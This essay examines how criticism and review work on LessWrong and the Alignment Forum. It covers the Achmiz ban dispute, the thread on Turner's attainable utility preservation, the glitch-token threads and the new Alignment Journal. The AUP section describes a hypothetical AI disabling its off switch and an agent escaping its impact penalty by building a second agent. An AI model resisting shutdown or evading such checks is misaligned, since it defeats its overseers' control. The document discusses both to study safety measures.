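The starting assumption fits theoretical work best. TurnTrout, a researcher whom the commenter quoted, complained that many standard ideas in alignment make no testable predictions until an AI takeoff has already begun. Experimental work is easier to check, because someone can repeat the experiment or find a bug in the code. As the field has become more experimental, readers have gained more ways to judge quality besides approval.

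The experiments on names only partly support the claim that people use status as a substitute for judgement. A Nobel laureate's name changed reviewers' opinions of the same paper, but reputable commenters on the news site kept most of their advantage in upvotes when their names were hidden. In an anecdote from within the alignment community, TurnTrout said he had several times persuaded someone that one claim was true and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, which the person still rejected.

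Researchers can gain status outside LessWrong, which weakens the next step in the argument. Hadfield-Menell became an MIT researcher without the forum's approval, and Shah moved to DeepMind after publicly rejecting much of viewpoint X. The feedback loop is stronger for an independent newcomer whose reputation depends on LessWrong alone. But one researcher who mainly publishes elsewhere thought that the forum rewards people more for finding fault with others' approaches than for developing their own, which would mean that even these newcomers don't win approval simply by agreeing.

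The commenter who described the loop suggested competitions in which judges compare two anonymous alignment proposals on how well each handles every possible safety problem. Winners would then gain status from work judged without their names. Anonymity would keep names from influencing the judges, but judges with viewpoint X could still prefer proposals that fit it.

Little-known people have been heard when they criticised prominent ones. An outsider's complaint helped change the Alignment Forum's submission rules, and a reader who couldn't follow the notation in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* drew out what one of its authors considered the strongest objection to the theory. Both critics raised a specific point that the person responsible could answer, and they didn't need a famous ally to be heard.

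In a third, less encouraging case, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and a mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment wrote a private list of disagreements. The student posted it only after Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had published a similar list. Yudkowsky replied to the student, asked why the list had been private, and urged people with disagreements or solutions to speak up.

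The student replied that the main reason was the effort of turning notes into a proper post. The second was a fear that readers would dismiss the views of someone unknown as a newcomer's ramblings, at a time when the student's reputation mattered especially. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that his dismissals of other people's work taught them to keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution. Christiano's post had given the student an opening, but critics who never get one can't be counted from the threads.

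## The cost of answering critics, and the dispute over banning one of them

A critic can ask a question in a minute and never come back, and few readers will hold it against them. The author usually feels obliged to answer, because readers may assume that silence means there is no answer. LessWrong's users have argued about this imbalance for years, mostly over one prolific commenter, Said Achmiz, whom the site banned in August 2025. They argue from personal experience and close reading of particular threads, and nobody has measured how much time critics and authors actually spend.

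### Why researchers stay away

At a research retreat in 2019, Wei Dai found that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there rarely or never posted or commented on the two forums. He hadn't had a chance to ask them why, so his list of reasons in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* was partly guesswork. He suggested that people might be put off by harsh criticism, downvotes, fewer upvotes than they feel they deserve, or too little engagement of any kind. Writing a comment also takes more effort than talking, and the reply may come much later or never. He also listed reasons that come from having an audience: public discussion is more adversarial, writers can feel they have lost a debate when the other person gets more upvotes, and their mistakes stay on record.

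According to this list, both too much criticism and too little can put people off, so gentler criticism would solve only part of the problem. Dai also noted that these things bother some people more than others. A forum unpleasant enough to deter careless people who aren't easily upset will also lose some careful people who are. He suggested, among other things, being less critical of new users.

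Rohin Shah and TurnTrout had been discussing a post in the comments, then switched to private messages. Shah estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster than they would have by exchanging long comments. He thought this was mainly because they could reply immediately. Privacy and the small text box helped a little, because they could state things without justification and explain only the points they disagreed on. Shah posted a summary of the chat, but doubted that he would understand the chat itself two months later. Public comments are slower partly because they include the explanations that a newcomer reading along would need.

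Someone else in that discussion described feeling obliged to answer even irrelevant criticism, because bystanders might otherwise think there was no good reply. Another person minded such comments less when the critic said upfront that the point was a tangent.

### Habryka's argument for the ban

Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010. He also ran a website that hosts Yudkowsky's essays and helped to build GreaterWrong. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Oliver Habryka wrote that he had spent around 100 hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. He was now giving up and banning him for three years. His argument runs roughly as follows:

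1. Answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it.
2. Achmiz's questions often implied blame, which he denied when authors objected.
3. Authors couldn't safely ignore him, because readers would hold their silence against them.
4. Some authors therefore posted less or left.
5. Milder measures had failed.

The first figure is Habryka's guess. If it is right, five critics who spend six minutes each can give an author two and a half hours of work. Habryka doesn't think this does any harm among people who trust each other. But a hostile commenter can exhaust any author, however good the post, just by continuing to ask questions.

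To explain deniable blame, Habryka describes a mathematics seminar. Someone asks how the speaker got from one step of a proof to the next, and the question could express either confusion or a suspicion that the proof is wrong. Such questions are healthy there. Tone of voice usually shows which one the person means, and someone who keeps asking questions with easy answers loses standing. On a forum, people come and go, nobody hears a tone of voice, and few readers remember how the critic behaved last month. An author who complains about an insinuation has to prove it was there, while the critic can say he only asked a question.

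Habryka also argues that moderators should punish hidden aggression more severely than open aggression because they catch it less often. If someone gains 10 points from an offence and expects moderators to catch one offence in five, only a penalty above 50 points will deter them. This is standard reasoning in the economics of crime, but it assumes that the people punished are guilty. Because hidden aggression is ambiguous, moderators can also more easily mistake an honest questioner for a hostile one, and a heavier penalty makes that mistake worse.

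Moderators had used milder measures since the site's relaunch. They warned Achmiz around 2017 and again in 2018, and they encouraged authors to bar him from their own posts. In 2023, after a long conflict between Achmiz and the writer Duncan Sabien, they limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Raemon, who handled that case, wrote in *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)* that both men were trying hard to be good citizens of a different country from the one the moderators were building. He thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and the first couple in a thread were usually worth having, but the trouble came when the exchange went on. Four of the resulting arguments about Achmiz ran to about 190,000 words, by Habryka's count.

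Habryka thought LessWrong could go wrong in two ways. It could develop a culture of contempt, where people tear ideas down without saying exactly what is wrong with them and nobody learns to do better, or a culture of empty praise, like that of a professional network whose members protect each other's reputations. He accepted that Achmiz helped protect the site from empty praise and that many users valued him for it, but he thought that Achmiz also moved the site towards contempt, and that contempt was now the greater danger.

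### Davis's reply and Achmiz's own

Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for LessWrong, answered in May 2026 with *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, which is about 18,000 words long. Davis first addresses the complaint that critics attack details that the post's conclusion doesn't depend on. He argues that errors in such details can still mislead readers, so someone should point them out. He also asks why an author would include a passage they consider too unimportant to correct.

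Davis also notices that the complaint, as Habryka reports it, doesn't accuse the critics of being wrong, and infers that bad arguments and misrepresentation aren't a widespread problem on the site. This inference is weak because, in the same passage, Habryka describes threads derailed by a commenter's "extremely confident assumption" about what the author meant, which is a complaint about misreading. Raemon had also reported in 2023 that both new and established users often complained of nitpicking comments that seemed to miss the point.

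Davis agrees that asking a question is usually easier than answering it but denies that this matters, because an honest author gains from a question that exposes a flaw and readers can downvote a stupid one. Davis adds that authors are rewarded for the extra work, since thorough answers often earn high karma and probing questions rarely do. These arguments assume that readers can tell good questions from bad and that enough of them vote. That assumption is least plausible several replies down a thread, where few people vote.

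Davis's most interesting argument is that an author's silence is some evidence that they can't answer a question. Some authors ignore a question because they are busy or missed it, but others do so because they have no answer, so a rule against drawing any conclusion from silence would require readers to believe something false.

Silence is some evidence that an author has no answer, but its strength depends on how often authors who could answer don't reply. Suppose 30% of the authors who receive a certain question have no answer, and 90% of those stay silent. If only 10% of the other authors stay silent, a silent author is 79% likely to have no answer. If 60% of the others stay silent, the figure is 39%, not much higher than the original 30%. Silence is therefore weakest as evidence about authors with many other reasons not to reply, and a limit of one or three comments a day gives a newcomer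 an obvious one.

Habryka had quoted Achmiz as writing in 2020 that an author who doesn't answer simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant." Davis replies that Achmiz qualified this the same day, saying the answer could come from another reader, a link or a later post. In 2023 Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought unproductive, including his own. But he considered requests for definitions and examples almost inherently productive, so this advice didn't cover the questions that authors complained about most.

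Achmiz had already published a reply to the ban. In it, he said he disagreed with Habryka about how to comment, and objected to Habryka's describing this as a failure to "understand." He also thought the seminar comparison depended on his questions having easy answers. He invited readers to look up every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often the author readily gave some. This would be a good test, although he didn't supply the count himself. A low figure would show that many posts made claims their authors couldn't illustrate, but not that those claims mattered to the posts' conclusions.

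Achmiz had a stronger case about the authors he had supposedly driven away. Habryka had named several, including Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers associated with the site. When Davis asked him, Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience of him. Jacob Falkovich, whom Habryka had also named, had told Achmiz in 2018 that his impression of him had changed from negative to positive. Achmiz said that no such claim that he knew of had turned out to be true. Habryka then found a comment to Achmiz in which Sabien said he had published an essay elsewhere specifically because of him, and Achmiz accepted the example.

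Other writers had found Achmiz unpleasant, and one said it would be good if he left. Raemon had also recalled private complaints from seven well-established users in 2023. One named Achmiz as their reason for leaving, and three or four others treated him as a central example of what made them take part less. The fourth premise is therefore probably true of a few people, but there is no public evidence that it is true of many.

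Habryka answered that he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the threads himself. Davis responded, convincingly, that if Achmiz's comments were bad enough to threaten the site, we would expect authors to complain, so any reason to doubt the complaints is also a reason to doubt Habryka's account of the harm.

### Whether authors could have banned him themselves

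Davis's main practical objection is that authors already had a remedy. Since 2018, LessWrong has let authors with enough karma delete comments on their posts and ban particular users from commenting on them. *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018) set the threshold at 100 karma for posts on a personal blog and 2,000 for posts on the front page. Davis gives the current figures as 50 and 2,000. Eight users had banned Achmiz from their posts, and Davis saw no need to ban him from everyone else's.

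Habryka thought this remedy worked only if authors could use it without being attacked for it. He wrote that after one author banned Achmiz in the summer of 2025, Achmiz and others called that author a coward on Achmiz's own page. Achmiz denied ever calling for authors to face censure. Davis defended his comments about author-level bans as fair, arguing that someone who can no longer reply in a discussion may reasonably want others to know why he has gone quiet.

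The bans have drawbacks for readers too. In the discussion of the 2018 announcement, one commenter argued that bans tempt authors to silence their most effective critics when the authors are least able to judge them fairly. A moderator replied that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which may be more useful than a reply buried in a thread. The commenter answered that bans still discourage others from criticising and make the remaining criticism harder to find. A second moderator shared this worry but wanted authors to have some protection from people they had good reason to avoid.

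Several people preferred an ignore button like GreaterWrong's, which hides a user's comments only from the person who presses it. This would spare authors the unpleasantness and leave the criticism visible to everyone else. It wouldn't help an author who mainly fears what other readers will conclude from an unanswered question, because they would still see it. An author-level ban removes that pressure by removing the question, even when it is a good one.

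### A dispute about yeast

Both sides cite the thread under *Zetetic explanation*, a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman. Hoffman argued that a good explanation lets the audience follow how people might have discovered the thing being explained. His chemistry lessons had taught him to manipulate symbols but had nothing to do with the skills characters use in Robinson Crusoe or time-travel stories. He gave an explanation of yeast as a better example. Microbes live on grain, wet flour left standing ferments, and bakers learned to save part of a good batch to start the next one. Much later, people isolated yeast and sold it as a standard product.

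Achmiz's first comment quoted two of Hoffman's sentences side by side, one about explanations that have no connection to ordinary life and the other about the stories, and added "Hm." He later explained that he thought skills in adventure fiction were a poor model for teaching real ones. He also disputed that Hoffman's account would make anyone competent with yeast. When Hoffman suggested that a reader could now make hard cider from apples, Achmiz cited instructions according to which the crude method gives poor results, and asked whether Hoffman or anyone he trusted had made good cider that way. Hoffman stopped replying to him.

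The objection had some merit. Hoffman had called such explanations "empowering", so it was fair to ask what a reader could do after reading one. A longer comment made the point better by arguing that someone who watches a video about how a factory makes jelly beans may feel enlightened but still can't make any. However, Hoffman's post does include usable instructions for a sourdough starter, and he had claimed only that readers would be competent or would at least have an idea of how to learn. Disappointing cider is some evidence that readers don't become competent, but hardly any that they have no idea how to learn. It is also weak evidence against the post's main thesis, that explaining how people discovered something helps others understand it.

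Hoffman wrote at the time that he would have been happy with a comment saying that claim X seemed to contradict claim Y, because he could then have explained what he meant by X. He objected to sarcasm and to having to guess what the criticism was, which gave him an unlimited amount of work. Achmiz answered that proposing an idea is easy and checking it is the author's job. He argued that most critics would say nothing if every criticism had to be a small essay. A short comment can also help people other than the author, for instance by showing readers that others share their doubts.

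Habryka later wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much thinking in the rest of the thread. That is unfair, because Achmiz wrote more than a dozen further comments, almost 6,000 words in all, and Habryka himself had praised one of them as "a great comment." But the thread supports a narrower complaint that the moderator Ben Pace had made in 2018. Achmiz did that thinking only after posting three short comments implying that Hoffman had obviously made a mistake, and by then Hoffman had already put effort into working out what the mistake was supposed to be.

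Pace also spent hours writing a summary of what he thought Achmiz believed. Achmiz gave no sign at first that it was inaccurate, but later said it mixed passable paraphrase with caricature. Achmiz concluded that reading charitably had left Pace thinking he understood when he didn't. Others replied that this was why the summary was useful, since Achmiz could have corrected it. About a week later, the moderators gave Achmiz an official warning.

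Another reader had told Hoffman that people often started bread with yeast from fruit, and Hoffman called this an important omission if true. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), Hoffman wrote that Achmiz's comments may have drawn his attention away from a better one by Douglas Knight, probably the one about fruit. The main loss may have been the discussion of fruit, which Hoffman had no energy left to pursue.

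Habryka guessed that Achmiz played a part in Hoffman's leaving the site. Hoffman, who published 21 more posts in the two years after the thread, denied that it was a major reason. He blamed the moderators' handling of a different conflict, along with low-value comments in general. He found Achmiz annoying, but said that one comment that changed his mind about something important would have far outweighed the annoyance. He thought the ban was "stupid" because, in his view, agreeable people who make bad arguments without upsetting anyone do the site more harm.

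### What readers said to Davis

One commenter replying to Davis distinguished two kinds of correction that people in the dispute had confused. Pointing out that a sum in a proof should start from 1 instead of 0 is helpful even if the proof survives, whereas telling someone who says they need to fill their car with gas that they mean the tank is only tiresome. The commenter thought that people accused Achmiz of the second kind while his defenders heard an attack on the first, and judged his opening comment to Hoffman to be closer to the second. Davis replied that authors have a motive to confuse the two, and also to describe serious errors as minor. Authors do have that motive, but critics also have a motive to describe trivial points as serious, so someone has to look at each case.

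Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board, thought that Davis wanted to give authors' feelings no weight. He argued that a forum that needs people to welcome correction must consider what makes them welcome it, and that simply demanding it may not work. His example was the Royal Society, the scientific body founded in 1660, whose members thought about manners because they wanted everyone to keep attending and supplying results. Davis objected that the society succeeded by experimenting and taking nobody's word for anything.

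Another reader, who had studied some of the early sources, suggested a way to reconcile them. The society's members made checking each other's results a shared duty, so a gentleman could ask how an experiment worked without questioning anyone's honour. If his own attempt failed, he reported the different result without accusing anyone of lying. On this account, good manners made criticism less burdensome without weakening it.

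Another reader had found Achmiz helpful on the whole, felt safer in tense threads when he was there, and imagined his objections while drafting posts. But this reader still thought the moderators were right to ban him, since they had limited time and had looked hard for an alternative. The two judgments are compatible, because a critic can improve many posts and still take up more time than the moderators have.

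### What carries over to a first alignment post

Most authors in this dispute were established, and few of the posts were about alignment. A beginner is more likely to get no substantive criticism than too much of it. Still, some of the burdens of answering critics are greater for a newcomer.

Author-level bans are little use to newcomers, who don't have the karma required to impose them. In 2023 Raemon advised authors to strongly downvote an unproductive critic, say that they won't engage, perhaps link to an earlier explanation, and move on. But a new user's strong downvote is worth only one point, and a new user has no earlier explanation to link to. The moderators have said that authors needn't answer every question, but Habryka admits that most people have never read the thread where they said it.

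Newcomers also know nothing about the critic, so a first-time author may take a comment like "Hm." as the verdict of the whole field. A regular can interpret it using years of the critic's earlier comments. Falkovich's opinion of Achmiz changed when Achmiz said that he was disagreeable on purpose, because Falkovich then stopped taking the criticism as a sign of dislike.

An author can't judge from a comment's length or tone whether it needs an answer. Suppose a newcomer proposes a training penalty to stop a model from misleading people. One reader asks, "What counts as misleading?" Another writes four paragraphs about whether the method is really a form of reinforcement learning. The short question needs an answer, because without a definition nobody can tell whether the penalty works. The long comment can wait unless the proposal relies on some property of reinforcement learning. If the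 author can't tell whether an objection matters, they can ask the critic which conclusion would change if it were right. That takes a minute and returns some of the work to the critic.

If the question does matter and the author has no answer, the best reply is to admit it and edit the post to say so. This takes little time, though it may hurt the author's pride, and readers don't have to guess what silence means. Critics can also help by naming the two claims that seem to conflict, which is the form Hoffman prefers. Doing so would have added perhaps a minute to writing the comment that began the argument about yeast.

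In that thread, Achmiz also proposed a system that might suit newcomers better than either of the cultures Habryka feared. A post would start on its author's personal page, where readers could help develop the idea and offer gentle criticism, perhaps only on request. With the author's consent, it could then move to the front page and face full scrutiny, and it could go back for revision as often as necessary. Hoffman said this solved the wrong problem, since he objected to the insults and vagueness, not the high standard. A beginner with a half-formed idea might find the first stage more useful than Hoffman did, provided the post eventually reached the second.

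Both sides also make predictions about who stays. One commenter on the ban asked for less criticism of little-known authors, because harsh threads select for people who can bear them. Davis predicts instead that a site which removes persistent critics will attract people who don't care whether what they write is true. LessWrong could begin to test these predictions by comparing how many newcomers post again after threads with and without a long critical exchange, and how many mistakes their later posts contain. Counting the newcomers who return would be fairly easy, but it wouldn't show whether their posts had improved.

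## Whether comment threads correct errors

A mistake can remain uncorrected after a long and intelligent discussion. For a thread to correct it, somebody has to notice it and explain it clearly. Other readers have to see the explanation, the author has to accept it, and the correction has to appear in the post or the author's later work. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, only about a third of mistakes would be corrected.

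A comment thread can correct the author, the post, or both. An author who changes their mind may never edit the post, so new readers keep learning the old version. An author may also reword a sentence to satisfy a critic without changing their mind. A newcomer who wants training mainly needs the thread to change what they think, while someone who finds the post years later needs the text to be right.

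Nobody has counted how often threads on the two forums complete these steps. This section uses two threads, from 2018 and 2023, because the people whose posts were discussed kept publishing on the same subjects, so their later work can be compared with the criticism. Choosing threads this way makes them unrepresentative, since it excludes researchers who gave up after a bad thread. Both threads also drew far more comments than most newcomers can expect. Because they predate the surge in AI-written submissions, they are a poor guide to the comments a first post gets today.

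### A graduate student's impact measure

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was a graduate student new to the field, with three earlier posts on the subject, when he published *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). He had an academic adviser and a supervisor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and four other people had given him detailed feedback before he posted, so some mistakes had already been corrected when the thread began.

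The post is about impact measures, which penalise an AI system for having large effects on the world, so that a badly chosen goal leads to small harms instead of large ones. Turner called his version attainable utility preservation (AUP). He later described the aim on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an agent that can act while preserving its ability to do a range of things. If one of those things turns out to be what people really wanted, the agent can still do it.

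AUP gives the agent a main goal and a set of goals for measuring impact. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal in the set after taking the action, and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty(action) = Σ w × |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

Here Q is the best score the agent expects to reach on a goal, and w is that goal's weight. The agent then scales the penalty by comparing it with the effect of something trivial, such as making one paperclip.

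In one of Turner's toy examples, a robot gets one point for painting a square and a penalty for ruling out any of four equally weighted goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in a closet and being outside it. Painting rules out an unpainted square, so the penalty is 1/4. Turner's scaling doubles this to 1/2, so the robot still gains half a point. Walking into the closet, which has a one-way door, would rule out two of the goals. The scaled penalty would be a full point, with no reward.

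The penalty also applies when an action makes the agent more capable. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that somebody is about to switch it off. Disabling the switch would improve its prospects on every goal by 0.95, and the penalty is twice that, or 1.9. The main goal is worth at most one point, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Turner hoped this would discourage an agent from seizing power, since power helps with almost any goal.

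### What the critics changed

Rohin Shah thought such an agent might never do anything useful. Turner had listed the properties a good impact measure should have and marked AUP as satisfying all of them. Shah pointed out that a fixed penalty of 1.01 on every action would also satisfy them all, except the requirement that the measure make intuitive sense. An agent with that penalty would never act, but the list didn't require that an agent be able to accomplish anything.

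Shah also thought, more generally, that it was hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work. Turner agreed that AUP ought to be more permissive, and said he had concentrated on making sure nothing bad got through. But he thought it was far too early to call achieving all three impossible. He pointed out that he was one person who had worked on the idea for two months, and that people had been wrong before about what impact measures couldn't do. Shah then admitted that he had stated his claim too loosely, and restated it as a demand that anyone proposing an impact measure explain why the argument didn't apply to theirs.

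Shah and Turner had both changed their positions, and their disagreement had narrowed. Shah had also told Turner that he would be persuaded by an argument covering all possible cases. The absence of a known counterexample wouldn't be enough, because he had usually looked for one himself and thought one might still exist. A good supervisor gives this kind of advice, and a newcomer could apply it to any later proposal.

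Little of this appears in the post itself, which still has its ticks, including the one for being independent of human values. Turner's change of mind appears in an August 2019 comment under Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), where he wrote that his own list should no longer guide the field and that Shah's three requirements were about right. He had accepted the requirements after about eleven months, but not the claim that nobody could meet all three. Victoria Krakovna, who also works on impact measures, went further on AXRP (2021), where she credited Shah with the point that a useful measure independent of human values is impossible, and largely agreed with him.

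Readers also suggested two smaller corrections, and Turner made only one. He had written that if an agent understood people's preferences perfectly, there would be no large impacts to complain about. A reader replied that there might well be large impacts, but that people would welcome them. Turner agreed and promised to fix the sentence, and the current version says that nobody would be complaining about impact. Another reader found the proof of Turner's first theorem unclear because it relied on an undefined notion of a "high scoring" observation, and sketched a simpler construction. The post still contains the original proof. The theorem may still be true, but anyone who agrees with Zack Davis that details deserve correction would have wanted the proof fixed before the sentence.

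### An objection that failed and one that came back

On 25 September 2018, about a week after Turner's post, a critic published a separate post with two objections. One concerned a "scrambler", a device that changes which action reaches the outside world when the agent chooses one. The agent knows exactly how the device works, so it can still get any result it wants by picking the right input. The critic argued that AUP would still treat switching it on as an enormous impact.

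Turner answered that the scrambler does interfere with something important, because the agent can no longer follow its programmed plan of doing nothing. The critic called this a valid point but still found the high penalty conceptually untidy. They accepted that it wouldn't make the agent behave badly, and dropped the objection within a few comments.

The critic's other, more serious objection was that the agent could use its first move to build a second agent, which would pursue the main goal without restraint while keeping the first agent's penalties low. Turner replied that his post already described this trick, which somebody had suggested to him that summer, and included a rule against it. The rule, called intent verification, penalises any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to its main goal than doing nothing would.

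The critic apologised for missing that part, then objected to the rule itself, arguing that a cautious agent also gives up some of its main goal. If it stops at one paperclip, it gives up the chance to make more, so a rule that punishes such choices could punish caution along with cheating. Turner thought that a modest action could still be better than nothing and therefore pass, but he called it an open question how far this held. The critic offered to continue on Skype or by private message, where other readers couldn't have followed the discussion.

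Although missing a section usually suggests a careless critic, Turner did more than reply that the worry was already covered. This was fortunate, because the worry came up again. A later post argued that an agent could escape AUP by building another agent, since the penalty refers only to the first one. When a reader summarised that argument for a newsletter, the post's author had to correct the summary, which suggests that even interested specialists found the problem hard to state.

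The whole discussion had this kind of difficulty. One participant complained that Turner's usual answer was that AUP wouldn't do that, and suspected that none of the commenters really understood his idea. This participant began deriving simple consequences of the idea and asking whether each was right. One was that in a fully predictable world, an agent under intent verification would put off acting until the last possible moment. Turner first answered "Don't think so in general?" and later agreed that it was true for the environments in question. It took several comments to establish what the proposal implied, and only then could anyone say whether the implication was a fault.

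### Where the corrections ended up

Turner seems to have taken the confusion as a criticism of his writing. In December 2018 he published *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which introduced a paper with a new explanation, simpler mathematics and very little notation. By February 2019 he had written a version with his supervisor and his adviser, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which they revised until June 2020. Under the original post, a reader asked whether there was still any reason to read it, since the paper was easier to follow.

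The December post also contains an unprompted correction. Turner suspected that one bad result came from the way his agents had learned, and that another score, 14 successes in 20 runs, was too low. He wrote that he would check when he got back to university. A later note confirms his suspicion and links to both the updated paper and the original.

About a year later, when LessWrong was choosing its best posts of 2018, Turner reviewed his own. He wrote that he had spent much of the year thinking about his "pedagogical mistakes" and was writing a new series to fix them. If he were starting again, he would explain AUP as a penalty on an agent for becoming more powerful. So the thread probably helped to correct the author, and through him several later works, although the post itself changed very little. The thread was not the only cause, because his supervisor, his adviser and his early readers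 were criticising the same ideas in private.

### Odd tokens and many readers

The second thread relied less on expertise than the first and more on having many readers. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which a separate program, the tokenizer, has learned to recognise. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), two junior researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, reported that certain tokens made OpenAI's GPT models produce bizarre answers, but they did not have a full explanation for where the tokens came from.

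Commenters supplied much of the explanation for why certain tokens could break a language model. One recognised several of the tokens as the names of Reddit users in a group that counts upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. Another commenter explained that the names appeared so often in the tokenizer's training data that they became tokens of their own. The developers had apparently later filtered out comments with so little text, so the model had almost no chance to learn what those tokens meant.

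This filled a gap more than it corrected an error, and it went quickly because it needed only one person who happened to know Reddit's counting group. The post eventually had 683 points and 206 comments, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*. A post with ten readers would have been much less likely to reach that person, however good those readers' comments were.

Commenters also responded well to an apparent authority. One of the odd tokens was "gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, who joined the comments and introduced himself as "one of the GPT3 basilisks". He guessed why his name and that of another Bitcoin developer, Peter Todd, had become tokens. Having a token named after him gave Maxwell no special knowledge of OpenAI's data, and nobody treated him as if it did. Other commenters challenged his guess, and Rumbelow and Watkins reported both the guess and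 the challenge in *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), concluding that "No one really knows."

A commenter who questioned the work's originality was less successful. They said a 2019 academic paper had done the same thing by constructing the worst possible prompt to feed into a model. Someone else skimmed the paper, found no sign of the odd tokens, and asked whether the commenter had meant only one part of the post. That was a good question, because the post contained both a method for generating prompts and the discovery of the tokens. The objection may have been fair to the method, but it was wrong about the tokens. An author who accepted it might have abandoned the more interesting result.

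Work on the problem continued well beyond the original thread. Someone who had not helped write the posts later checked every token on the third post's list and traced the source of almost all of them. They searched a public recreation of GPT-2's training text and prompted the model itself. Their write-up started from a statement that Rumbelow and Watkins had made about one token.

It helped that people could check these claims by searching. Finding out whether a username belongs to a counting group takes a minute. Turner's readers had to follow several pages of definitions before they could tell whether there was a problem, and the most useful of them already worked on the same topic. A newcomer with a mistake in a long derivation is closer to Turner's position than to Rumbelow and Watkins's, and probably has fewer specialists reading.

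### Whether commenters can judge the details

Shah himself doubted that the forums were good at this. During LessWrong's review of its posts from 2021, somebody reported that many people, including Shah, wanted more of a review process for alignment research. Shah replied that he had complained about conceptually confused work and about posts that state a conclusion without arguing for it. But he didn't expect reviews to help, because the reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, had the same view of a review on the Alignment Forum.

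Shah imagined that reviewers would mostly repeat old disagreements about whether a kind of research was worth doing. He thought it would be more useful for them to examine the details, but that commenters on the two forums weren't very good at this and typically didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper. In his experience, academic reviewers spend most of their effort on details and usually ask only briefly whether the work is new and addresses a problem that others consider important.

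One reply exposed a flaw in this argument. A reviewer doesn't have to make fewer mistakes than the author, only different ones. For example, a student can find a missing step in an expert's proof. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case, but he still expected reviewers to miss the problems.

A member of LessWrong's team thought it somewhat self-defeating to complain about sketchy work while refusing to review it, and suggested that researchers could choose work they respected and review it in whatever way they found useful. Shah answered that he had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, but that most of the work he was keen on appeared in papers, and he gave their authors feedback privately. He said that making this feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain it to readers with very different backgrounds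 and would hold himself to a higher standard.

If that estimate is roughly right, it explains much about who gets corrected. An expert with a spare hour can help several people they know, or write a small part of one public review. Newcomers who don't know any experts depend on public reviews. Shah's comments to Turner show how valuable such reviews can be, and his later remarks suggest why they are rare.

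In the same discussion, the team member pointed to a series of long published conversations between researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and people who disagreed with them. Many readers had changed their views, but the participants mostly hadn't. Shah guessed that he had spent about six months of his life on such debates. A thread may therefore help readers even if the author concedes nothing, although an outsider can't tell unless those readers say so.

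### Reviews that don't depend on chance

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to supply what ordinary comments lacked with a short-lived peer review project. One of their reviews covered a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what researchers could build with a trillion times as much computing power. The reviewers first summarised the post to make sure they had understood it. They then judged the argument with its assumptions granted, asked how relevant those assumptions were, and suggested further work. Such a review helps an author much more than a stray objection, because the reviewers commit to an opinion of the whole piece. The three ran out of time, as one would expect from Shah's estimate of the effort involved.

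In LessWrong's annual Review, users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on which have lasting value. The results for 2018 came out in January 2020. That is too late to save a newcomer from an early mistake, but the Review gives people a reason to return to an old post and say what became of it. Under Turner's post, one reviewer wrote that his work had taken impact measures further than the reviewer had thought possible. Another felt bad about writing a review that was negative on balance, but thought Turner's self-criticism shouldn't be the only assessment because authors may have a distorted view of their own work.

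In the discussion with Shah, somebody suggested doing different kinds of review at different times. Detailed checking is most useful soon after publication, before others build on a result, whereas its importance may be better judged two years later. The annual Review is well timed for judging importance. It also favours posts that people remember, so a newcomer's neglected post is unlikely to be nominated.

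Journals and conferences, unlike forums, require someone to read a submission. But a researcher in another LessWrong discussion listed reasons alignment researchers often avoid these venues. A decision within four months counts as fast, few reviewers know the field, and many make little effort or complain about side issues. Learning to write a paper that a machine-learning conference will accept can take up much of the first year or two of a doctorate. An independent researcher replied that this was too hard to do without an academic collaborator.

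That researcher had heard people argue that none of this matters because alignment researchers already send each other their drafts. The researcher disagreed, because people tend not to seek criticism from those who think differently, and few enjoy giving it. The researcher proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews and aim to finish the first round in two weeks. Someone else objected that a new venue would divide readers' attention, and wanted to pay people to review research on LessWrong instead.

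### The Alignment Journal

A journal of roughly this kind is now starting up. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in early 2026 and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. The journal tentatively plans to pay reviewers and to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper, according to *An Alignment Journal features and policies*. In this short guide, a reviewer states what the paper contributes, who should read it and what its weaknesses are.

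Reviewer abstracts could help with two common failures of comment threads. Everyone who opens the paper would see the main criticism without searching through 200 comments, and the criticism would stay attached to the text even if the author never accepted it. Turner's post would have been a more reliable guide if a note at the top had explained Shah's objection to the list of ticks.

Later in the year, the Alignment Journal announced its senior editors, including Hadfield-Menell, who had supervised Turner when he was developing AUP, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose own post had waited more than five weeks for a comment. The journal had begun inviting submissions of selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Papers under review would appear on its homepage, where people could volunteer to review them, so an unknown researcher could offer to criticise a paper while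 still needing an invitation to submit one.

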